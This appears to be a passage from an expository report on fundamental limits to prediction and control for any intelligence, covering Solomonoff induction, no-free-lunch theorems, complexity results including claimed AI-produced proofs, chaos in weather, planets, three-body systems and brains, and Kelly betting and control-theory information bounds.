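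The proof does not depend on chaos or quantum randomness, and it covers machines more powerful than any computer. It holds even if someone programs the correct answer into the device beforehand. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, even about a clockwork universe. But he adds that such limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want to know about particular things, and for any given fact some device could infer it. For example, a second computer could report what the first one will display. Wolpert also rejects the broader claim that a prediction can never take account of its own effects, since control engineers have methods for making such predictions.

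*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) includes a related theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any set-up and still infer its answer correctly. Two rival AIs therefore could not both have this power over each other, however intelligent they were.

### The best possible learner

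No machine can predict everything, but mathematicians have an ideal against which to measure how fast a machine learns. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. His method treats every program that could have generated the data as a hypothesis. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method drops programs whose output doesn't match the data and uses the combined weight of the rest to predict the next digit.

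Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the method predicts a wrong digit, the programs that predicted that digit held at least half of the remaining weight, and they all drop out. The program that generates the sequence has weight 2⁻ᴷ and never drops out, so the total cannot fall below 2⁻ᴷ and can halve at most K times. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, even if the sequence goes on forever.

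Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for processes that involve chance. Let μₜ be the true probability that digit t is a 1, given the digits before it, and let Mₜ be the probability that his method assigns. Then

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ),

where the sum runs over all future digits, E is the average over the sequences that the process might produce, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The method gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the true process gives it. Measured in bits, it can therefore fall behind the true process by no more than K(μ) in total, and an error of size d costs at least 2d²/ln 2 bits. These program lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts them by at most a fixed amount.

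The bound limits errors in the predicted probabilities but doesn't reduce the randomness of the process. With Laplace's loaded coin, Solomonoff's method would learn that one side comes up 55 percent of the time and would still call 45 percent of tosses wrong. The bound also doesn't specify when errors will happen, so they could fall on the occasions that matter most.

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly. To check a program against the data, a computer has to wait for the program's output, and the halting problem means that no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped producing digits will ever produce another. The diagonal argument leads to the same conclusion. If a computer could run the method, some computable sequence would make it wrong every time, but the bound allows only a finite number of mistakes on such a sequence.

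AIXI, the perfectly general agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, extends the method from predicting to acting by picking the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the weighted programs. Genewein and colleagues list predicting how close an approximation could come with a given amount of computing as an open problem. The guarantee for prediction doesn't carry over to action, because one bad move can do permanent damage before the agent has learned to avoid it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a poor choice of programming language can make AIXI behave very badly, so whether it counts as the best possible agent depends on that choice.

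### No free lunch

Solomonoff's method succeeds by assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complex ones. The no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens to a learner without any such assumption. Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search in 1997. If all strings of ten binary digits are equally likely, the first nine don't help predict the tenth, and every method of predicting it is right half the time. More generally, no learning method beats any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible relationships between inputs and outputs.

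Worlds that look like noise dominate this average. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 1,000 digits can be output by a program even ten digits shorter than the string, whereas ordinary text and photographs compress by far more. The theorems show that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. They do not rule out a machine that beats people at every task people care about, because those tasks come from one highly patterned world.

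### Learning how a system behaves

A learner with too few assumptions may fail even with unlimited data. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) studies how to find a system's natural rhythms, meaning the frequencies at which it oscillates and the rates at which its patterns fade. These rhythms form the spectrum of the system's Koopman operator, a rule for how every possible measurement changes from one step to the next. The learner can have any number of pairs of snapshots, at any precision, with each pair showing a state and the state one step later.

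The proof constructs a system on which a given algorithm fails. It starts with a motion of a disk closely related to a rotation and supplies snapshots until the algorithm's estimate is close to the true spectrum. It then changes the motion between the points measured so far, which leaves all the earlier snapshots correct but makes the spectrum very different. It supplies more data until the estimate is close to the new spectrum, then changes the motion again. Repeating these steps produces a sequence of systems that converges on a final one, for which the algorithm's estimate never settles. Colbrook and colleagues also show that no randomized algorithm can guarantee more than a 50 percent chance of converging on the right answer.

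Colbrook and colleagues' theorem covers procedures that improve by letting one thing grow without end, such as the amount of data. This is narrower than the claim in The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal limits of AI* that some problems "cannot be solved by AI at all". Colbrook and colleagues also describe a procedure that works for every continuous system. It first takes unlimited snapshots with a fixed set of measurements, then enlarges the set, then tightens the tolerance for error. In theory, each stage must be complete before the next begins. A real learner cannot complete an infinite stage, so it has no general guarantee of how close its answer is to the correct one when it uses this procedure.

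The problem disappears if the learner knows that the system preserves volume as it evolves, as an idealized frictionless system does, and also knows a limit on how far apart a single step can carry two nearby states. The learner then needs only one growing stream of data, and it can calculate how large its error might be.

Colbrook and colleagues note that their adversarial systems belong to widely studied classes and deny that such failures are rare edge cases. But they tailor each system to the algorithm it defeats, and there is no reason to expect that in nature. They also find that conditions that make learning possible are common in physical systems. On satellite records of Arctic sea ice, their method predicted where ice would be two to six months ahead more accurately than both IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. It took less than a second to train on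 a laptop. This was a test on only one natural system, and they note that atmospheric chaos would still limit the forecasts even if the learner had the spectrum exactly right.

### Searching through too many possibilities

Some problems have a method that always works but takes too many steps to be practical. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each further choice doubles the work of trying them all. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, though most researchers expect that they differ. If they are the same, every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

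Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long, and by June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528. His route was therefore within a hundredth of one percent of the best, which would have been close enough for a delivery company. Proving that it was the very best took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years' work by one computer.

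Finding the shortest round trip is among the hardest problems of this type, but that classification covers exact answers in the worst case. The Swedish route shows how much easier it can be to find a good answer to a particular case, and a machine that plans deliveries or designs chips mostly needs good answers. For some problems, though, even getting within a certain margin of the best answer is as hard in the worst case as finding the best answer itself.

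Quantum computers would reduce the work of exhaustive search but not eliminate it. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities with about 0.79√N checks, so a trillion possibilities need fewer than 800,000. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do much better when checking possibilities is the only way to learn about the answer. A quantum computer can check a combination of all the possibilities at once, but each has only a small share, called its amplitude. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical amplitude is 1/√N. Each check can shift the machine's state by at most about twice the amplitude of the right answer, so a detectable shift takes on the order of √N checks. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possibilities and therefore needs about 2^(n/2) checks, a number that doubles with every two extra choices.

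Quantum computers can gain far more on problems with a special structure, such as factoring large numbers. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential gains always need such structure, at least when gains are measured by how often an algorithm consults its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 November 2026. The company also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, but the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

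### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many results about how long computations must take rest on unproved conjectures, and one of the most widely used conjectures is probably false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis.

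*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains the OpenAI result. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. This refutes the hypothesis, but the running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n, so whether P equals NP remains open.

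The refutations have strong support but remain claims. OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs. According to the blog post, it is safe to assume that the hypothesis is false, although its author had not checked the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations", and Eurasia Review still described them as claims in December.

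Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. If that figure is right, no machine could benefit from the algorithm, because even writing down such a problem would take more than the 10⁹⁰ bits that Lloyd estimates for the observable universe. But researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to derive lower limits on the time that many other problems require, and those derivations would no longer hold. Unlike the speed of light, limits of this sort depend on no one finding a better algorithm.

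AI companies have also claimed proofs that certain computations are hard. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* covers two proofs, published on 23 November 2026, of an algebraic counterpart to the claim that P and NP differ. The standard example is the permanent of a matrix, which has almost the same formula as the determinant. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs would show that no efficient arithmetic method exists for permanents. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's version, though there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result would not settle whether P equals NP, but Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof that they differ might not be far off.

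A day later OpenAI claimed to have proved that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the school method. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computing in today's AI models, so if the proof holds, it would set a minimum rate at which that work grows as the matrices get larger.

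## Calculations of how far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

Even an ideal reasoner cannot measure a system's starting state exactly. In a chaotic system, a small starting error δ₀ grows on average to δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for a time

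T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

When Δ is as large as the system's normal variation, T is the prediction horizon, after which the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in measurement precision adds the same amount of time, 2.3/λ, to the prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns to precision. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) gives figures for three bodies that attract one another in a region as wide as the Milky Way. The exponent is 0.1681 in the paper's units of time. If an astronomer knew the starting positions to a billionth of the galaxy's width, the error would grow as large as the galaxy in about 120 units. The paper also gives a case where the starting error is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of that width. This is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the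 scale at which physicists expect their current theories of gravity and quantum mechanics to break down. The horizon would be about 760 units, so 47 more decimal places of precision would make it only about six times as long.

The exponent is an average, and how fast errors grow depends on where the system starts. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Their solutions circle one of two lobes and occasionally cross to the other. Depending on where it starts, a ring of slightly different states either stays small or spreads until nobody can tell which lobe the system will be in. Forecasters can detect the difference with an ensemble forecast, a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting states whose spread shows the uncertainty.

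### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how errors grow using simple geometry. In its model, three round disks of radius R form a triangle near the top of a pinball table, with gaps of length L between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly.

Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. A ball that strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on is travelling along a line that passes R sin θ from the disk's centre, so the two balls' angles of impact differ by d/(R cos θ). Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so their directions then differ by twice as much, 2d/(R cos θ). They travel at least a distance L before the next bounce, by which time they are at least 2Ld/(R cos θ) apart. Since cos θ is at most 1, the distance between the balls grows by a factor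 of at least 2L/R at each bounce. With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres between them, that factor is 5.

After 12 bounces, an error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, enough for a ball aimed at the centre of a disk to miss it. The table applies the same growth factor to other starting errors.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
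|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres, about a hair's width | 4 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about an atom's width | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ metres, about the width of an atomic nucleus | 18 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Measuring the position to the width of a nucleus instead of an atom, ten thousand times more precisely, gains only about six bounces.

Heninger claims that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. This limit is too strict for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows the starting error to be as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which raises the limit to about 22 bounces. A full quantum calculation would not extend it further, because the ball's wave spreads at the same rate as the error in the classical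 calculation. In practice, air currents and vibrations would spoil the prediction much sooner.

The limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it does not cap a player's score. Heninger points out that professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them.

### When better data stops helping

In the pinball calculation, a better measurement always lets you predict further ahead. Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids, by contrast, cannot be predicted beyond a fixed time, however small the starting error.

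Palmer explains the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model has perfect observations and predicts large storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes the error at the old scale, but the remaining errors are in smaller patterns of air, where they grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the smaller boxes add three and a half days, the next halving adds half as much again, and the total is

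7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...) = 14 days.

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original horizon. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, each halving of the error lengthens the forecast by the same amount of time, so enough halvings could extend it to any length.

The ratio of one half is only an illustration, but the theory of turbulence supplies a real one. In a turbulent fluid, large swirls, called eddies, break into smaller ones and pass on their energy at a steady rate ε per kilogram. According to a theory that Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1941, an eddy of size ℓ moves at a speed of about (εℓ)^(1/3). It therefore turns over in a time of about

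τ = ℓ/(εℓ)^(1/3) = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

Halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. An error in one eddy disturbs the next size up in roughly one turnover. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies therefore reaches those of size ℓ after

τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...) ≈ 2.7τ.

The sum is finite only because small eddies turn over faster than large ones. If an eddy's speed were proportional to its size, all eddies would take equally long to turn over and the sum would grow without limit, as in ordinary chaos. In Lorenz's model, individual clouds could be predicted at most about an hour ahead, storm systems a few days and the largest patterns a few weeks.

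Scientists have questioned whether Lorenz's model represents the atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a distribution of energy usually associated with three-dimensional turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can make the largest motions more predictable. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluids, strictly have Lorenz's property. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) concludes from simulations and weather forecasts that the effect occurs in the atmosphere, but only intermittently. It found the effect for errors much smaller than weather systems but much larger than the eddies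 that friction smooths away.

In real air the sum stops at eddies around a millimetre across, because friction smooths out anything smaller. Below that size, errors grow as in ordinary chaos, and better measurements extend the forecast. But the smallest eddies turn over in about a fiftieth of a second, so measuring ten times more precisely would extend it by less than about a second.

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues asked whether the random motion of molecules is enough to make large eddies unpredictable. They chose conditions typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. No computer can simulate the full equations under those conditions, so they used a model that keeps only one variable for each size of eddy, with each size half the one before. They ran the model many times from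 the same starting state, with different random noise each time.

The noise made eddies of size ℓ unpredictable after 3.4 turnover times, close to the 2.7 in the simple sum. That is about 10 seconds for an eddy one metre across and 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. For eddies larger than about 10 centimetres, the strength of the noise hardly mattered. The resulting variations were at least ten thousand times larger than any the noise could cause directly at that size, so they must have grown from smaller eddies. Bandak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether real fluids do the same. If they do, no sensor network could predict individual gusts an hour ahead, because that would require tracking the molecules.

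*Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer in Physics Today, argues that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado because friction would damp out such a small movement. This objection concerns a single flap of a wing, whereas molecular noise acts everywhere and never stops. The practical importance of small eddies is also in doubt. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and suggest that errors in large-scale weather patterns may often limit regional forecasts. Better observations could reduce those errors, so forecasts may still have room to improve before reaching Lorenz's limit.

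### The planets

The motion of the planets, which gave Laplace his confidence in prediction, is also chaotic. Jacques Laskar, of the Paris Observatory, calculated in 1989 that small errors in the planets' positions grow by a factor of e about every 5 million years. If astronomers knew the Earth's position to within a metre and everything else perfectly, the error would take about 130 million years to become as large as the distance to the Sun. Knowing the position to within a millimetre would add 35 million years. Other uncertainties, such as those in the planets' masses, shorten the actual limit of prediction, which *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar 2012) puts at a few tens of millions of years.

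Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, simulated the solar system's next five billion years from many nearly identical starting states. According to the Cape Times' *Orbital chaos may result in collisions between Earth and other planets*, 25 of the 2,501 simulations ended with a severely disrupted solar system, and in each case the disruption began with Mercury's orbit. This is a rate of 1 percent, with a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. Science News' *Solar system’s future could be bumpy* reports that Mercury hits Venus in about 1.76 billion years in one simulation, and that Mars passes within 800 kilometres of the Earth in about 3.34 billion years in another.

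Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations of that near miss. Mars left the solar system in five of them, and all the others ended within 100 million years in a collision between two planets or between a planet and the Sun. According to the Paris Observatory, Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them and Venus hit the Earth in 18. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) reports one experiment in which Mercury fell into the Sun after 1.26 billion years and another in which Mars escaped after about 820 million years. These cases show that such futures are possible, but not how likely they are.

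If the Lyapunov time stays near 5 million years, an error of one Planck length in the Earth's position would grow to the Earth's distance from the Sun in about 530 million years. No imaginable measurement would therefore let even a much more capable machine calculate where the Earth will be on its orbit a billion years from now. Larger changes to an orbit can be predictable for longer than a planet's position on it. In the simulation in which Mars was ejected, small nudges to Mercury at 778 million years did not prevent Mercury's orbit from stretching, so an observer at that time could have foreseen the danger.

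### Three bodies and the Planck length

Three stars or black holes of similar mass are much less stable than the planets. They usually swing around one another chaotically until one escapes and leaves the other two as a pair. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen asked how precise a calculation must be to follow such a system until it breaks up.

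They simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses released from rest. When one body had escaped, they reversed every velocity and ran the simulation for the same length of time. Newton's laws work the same forwards and backwards in time, so a perfect calculation would return the bodies to where they started. If they did not return, rounding errors had grown until the calculation no longer described the original system. They reran the failed simulations with smaller errors, down to one part in 10⁷⁰, and the longest run took a month.

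At ordinary computer precision about half the systems failed the test. The fraction that failed at a precision of ε followed

log₁₀ f = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15,

so halving the number of failures takes more than ten billion times the precision. Boekholt and colleagues applied this formula to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, and putting ε = 10⁻⁵¹ into the formula gives f = 0.047. For up to 5 percent of such systems, then, a starting error of one Planck length would be enough to change how they break up.

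Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* that systems are more chaotic when the bodies start with ordinary orbital motion than when they are released from rest. They had expected the reverse, because bodies released from rest fall close to one another. But the systems with orbital motion lasted longer, which gave errors more time to grow. The unpredictable share of black-hole systems rose to about 30 percent. For three grains of dust it was about 50 percent, since an error has less far to grow before it is as large as the system.

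These percentages come from Newton's laws alone and assume the Planck length is the smallest error that matters, which no established theory guarantees. But Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculate that the gravity of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs such a system by more than a Planck length. A machine would have to include all those bodies in its calculation, so the limit does not depend on physics at the Planck scale.

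Even an unpredictable type of system includes some predictable cases. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) mapped how three-body encounters end for slightly different starting positions and found regular regions scattered among the chaotic ones. Both kinds of region still appeared when the map was magnified until neighbouring points were 1/320 of a Planck length apart. Inside a regular region, a small error in the measured starting state does not change the predicted outcome. A machine that measured the starting state well enough to know it was in a large regular region could therefore predict the outcome with confidence, though a system with a similar starting state might be impossible to predict.

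### What stays predictable

In a chaotic system, the details of a forecast usually become unreliable before the averages do. When Boekholt and colleagues calculated how long three-body systems would last, a crude simulation and a very precise one often gave different lifetimes for the same system. But the two distributions of lifetimes were so similar that a standard statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.72). An astronomer can therefore use the crude simulation to estimate how many triple systems survive a given time.

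An isolated system's total energy and angular momentum also stay constant, however chaotic its motion. According to Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, the most chaotic triples tend to lose all trace of their starting positions, so these two totals determine the odds of each outcome. In the turbulence model, Bandak and colleagues found that the speeds of the eddies settled into the same probability distribution whatever noise had started them. A machine with a good theory could calculate that distribution in advance. This is often enough for practical purposes, since a bridge designer, for example, needs to know how strong and how frequent gusts are but not when each will arrive.

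Heninger and Johnson describe two cases in which even the statistics are hard to predict. In a multistable system, the long-run averages depend on where the system starts. A forecaster who cannot tell which of two stable patterns the system will settle into does not know which averages to use, though an ensemble can still estimate the odds of each. In a non-stationary system, the statistics drift over time. If the drift is also chaotic, past records gradually stop being a guide to the future.

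These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a system may stay in one pattern for so long that its averages seem permanent, then switch. Palmer shows that adding random noise to Lorenz's 1963 equations makes the system stay longer in each lobe. The switches happen only in small regions, and noise can knock the system off course before it crosses. A superintelligence could find patterns of this sort that people have missed, so there may be far more room to improve predictions of a chaotic system's statistics than of its exact path.

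### Chaos in the brain

How far chaos limits the prediction of human behaviour depends on whether tiny disturbances in the brain grow large enough to change what a person does. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) summarizes evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in the sense organs can all behave either chaotically or non-chaotically, depending on conditions and stimuli. The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is much weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp are irregular, but it is hard to tell whether the cause is chaos or random noise, except in unusual situations such as epileptic seizures.

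Where neurons are chaotic, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original's activity within a second, but the horizon formula does not support such a short limit. If the copy started with errors of one part in ten billion, they would take 23 Lyapunov times, or up to 23 seconds, to grow as large as the normal activity. Making the copy a thousand times more precise would add only seven more Lyapunov times, so no copy could match a chaotic brain's activity for an hour.

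A copy of a brain that diverges from the original might still make the same decisions. When someone chooses between tea and coffee, the exact timing of each nerve impulse may not matter if the person nearly always prefers tea. People can predict much of one another's behaviour, and AI Impacts accepts that the relevant parts of the brain must therefore either not be chaotic or have stable statistics. Heninger and Johnson still think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable to any intelligence.

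The motion of molecules could affect a decision only if each level of the brain, from proteins to neurons to whole networks, amplified disturbances from the level below. If fine details average out at any one level, a simulation could safely ignore everything smaller. Nobody has shown whether such a level exists. AI Impacts reports that practically all neuroscientists think a model without quantum mechanics could capture everything relevant to behaviour, but considers it plausible that no such model exists.

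It also argues that chaos is probably useful to the brain, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. This is weak evidence, because chaos could be a harmless side effect of how neurons work. A direct test would have to trace a disturbance from a few molecules to a person's choice and compare that choice with what the person would have done without the disturbance. Since nobody can run the same brain twice from the same state, experimenters would have to infer the difference from many similar trials, in which the person's mood, memory and surroundings also vary.

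## Theorems on acting under uncertainty

A person balancing a broom on one palm can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. So a limit on prediction doesn't always limit action. Several theorems state how much information a machine of any design needs to act successfully.

### What a tip is worth

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before betting closes. The teams are evenly matched and bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler can stake all their money on each game and double it every time.

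Suppose instead that each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. Staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but a single wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of the money in hand. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so in the long run the number of doublings per bet is

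G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

The best fraction is f = q − p, which gives

G = 1 − [q log₂(1/q) + p log₂(1/p)].

The result of an even game has 1 bit of entropy, and the part in brackets is the entropy that remains after the tip. The difference is the mutual information between the tip and the result. If each tip gives a tenth of a bit of information about the result, the gambler can therefore double their money at most once every ten games, on average.

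For example, a gambler might know which side of a coin comes up 60 percent of the time, while the bookmaker does not and pays even money. This knowledge is worth 0.029 bits a toss, and the best stake is 20 percent of the gambler's current money. The table shows what becomes of $100 after 300 tosses if the favoured side comes up 180 times, the expected number.

| Share of money staked on each toss | Doublings per toss | Money after 300 tosses |
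|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | $9,100 |
| 20% | 0.029 | $42,000 |
| 40% | −0.004 | $48 |
| 50% | −0.049 | Less than a cent |
| 100% | None | Nothing |

All five gamblers have the same information, and three of them lose money by betting too much. Betting too little is also costly. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, calculates that a flat stake of $1 on each toss of this coin would earn only about $60.

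Kelly extended the result to any number of outcomes and any odds. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide the money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities after the tip, whatever the odds. In investment markets generally, mutual information is only an upper limit on the extra growth. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) credits this result to Barron and Cover.

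A bookmaker's cut can make a small advantage worthless. Laplace's loaded coin lands on one side 55 percent of the time. At even odds, a gambler who knew which side it favored could double their money about every 138 tosses. If a winning dollar returned $1.80 instead of $2, the average return would be 99 cents per dollar bet, and the gambler should not bet.

The limit applies to any machine, however intelligent, if all the data it holds counts as the tip. But a better reasoner could extract more of the available information from the same data and find more things to bet on. Even at 0.007 bits a bet, a thousand successive bets a day would double a fortune about seven times a day, until other people ran out of money or changed their odds. This growth requires reinvesting the winnings. Kelly gives the example of a man who can't reinvest because his wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He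 should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return.

### Measuring a system to control it

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derive a similar limit for steering a physical system. They measure control by how much it lowers the system's entropy. This is only part of the job, since a controller must also put the system in the right state, but no controller can hold a system in a chosen state without keeping its entropy low. Their inequality is

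ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

A controller that measures a system and acts on the result removes ΔH_closed bits of entropy, where ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C). ΔH_open is the most it could remove by acting without measuring, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C after the measurement. Each bit of information the controller gains about the system therefore allows it to remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

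For example, if a dial's pointer is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, its entropy is 3 bits. The controller can turn the pointer by any amount, but turning it blindly leaves all eight positions equally likely, so ΔH_open is zero. A sensor that shows which half of the dial the pointer is in supplies one bit. The controller can then turn the pointer into a chosen half, which leaves four possible positions, or 2 bits of entropy. To put the pointer in one exact position, the controller needs all 3 bits of information.

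The inequality follows in two steps. A measurement lowers the controller's uncertainty about the system by I(X; C) on average. The controller then acts blindly on the remaining uncertainty, and a blind action removes at most ΔH_open.

Some systems can be controlled without measurement. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, because friction turns its motion into heat, which moves its entropy into the surroundings. ΔH_open is positive for the marble. In a chaotic system, ΔH_open can be negative, because every available action may amplify small differences. The controller must then keep measuring just to stop its uncertainty from growing.

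*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, does not cover controllers that can remember and learn, leaving them for future work. Other theorems do cover learning machines. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) discusses limits on how well feedback can suppress outside disturbances. These limits hold for every stabilising controller that uses only past and present data, including one trained by deep learning.

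### How many bits a second

The data-rate theorem states how quickly a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system in place. Suppose that errors grow by a factor g at each step, and that the controller knows the system's position to within a width w. One step later the uncertainty is gw. A measurement of R bits can divide that range into 2ᴿ equal parts and identify the right one, which reduces the uncertainty to gw/2ᴿ. The uncertainty stays bounded only if R is at least log₂ g. If errors grow in several directions, the requirements add up:

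R ≥ log₂ g₁ + log₂ g₂ + ...

*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains that the critical data rate depends only on the product of the growth factors, so directions in which errors shrink do not increase it.

In the pinball calculation, errors grow fivefold per bounce, so a controller needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, new bits of information per bounce in each unstable direction. A ball moving at a steady speed on a flat table has one such direction. Predicting its path to within 2 centimetres after 100 bounces would require knowing the starting position to about 10⁻⁷² metres, far below the Planck length. A controller steering the ball through 100 bounces needs about 232 bits in all, but it can collect them a few at a time. At a metre per second, with disks 5 centimetres apart, the ball bounces up to 20 times a second, so the minimum is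 about 46 bits a second, far fewer than the millions a cheap camera delivers.

The controller must also be able to push hard enough and soon enough. Each bounce of delay makes the error five times as large, so a push three bounces late has to correct an error 125 times as large. For systems that change faster than a controller can measure and respond, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* proposes calculating each push one or more cycles ahead, although errors in the calculation then have longer to grow.

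Turbulent air is much harder to control. If a controller needed one new bit for every millimetre-wide eddy each time the eddy turned over, it would need about 50 billion bits a second for each cubic metre of air. It would also need some way to push each eddy separately.

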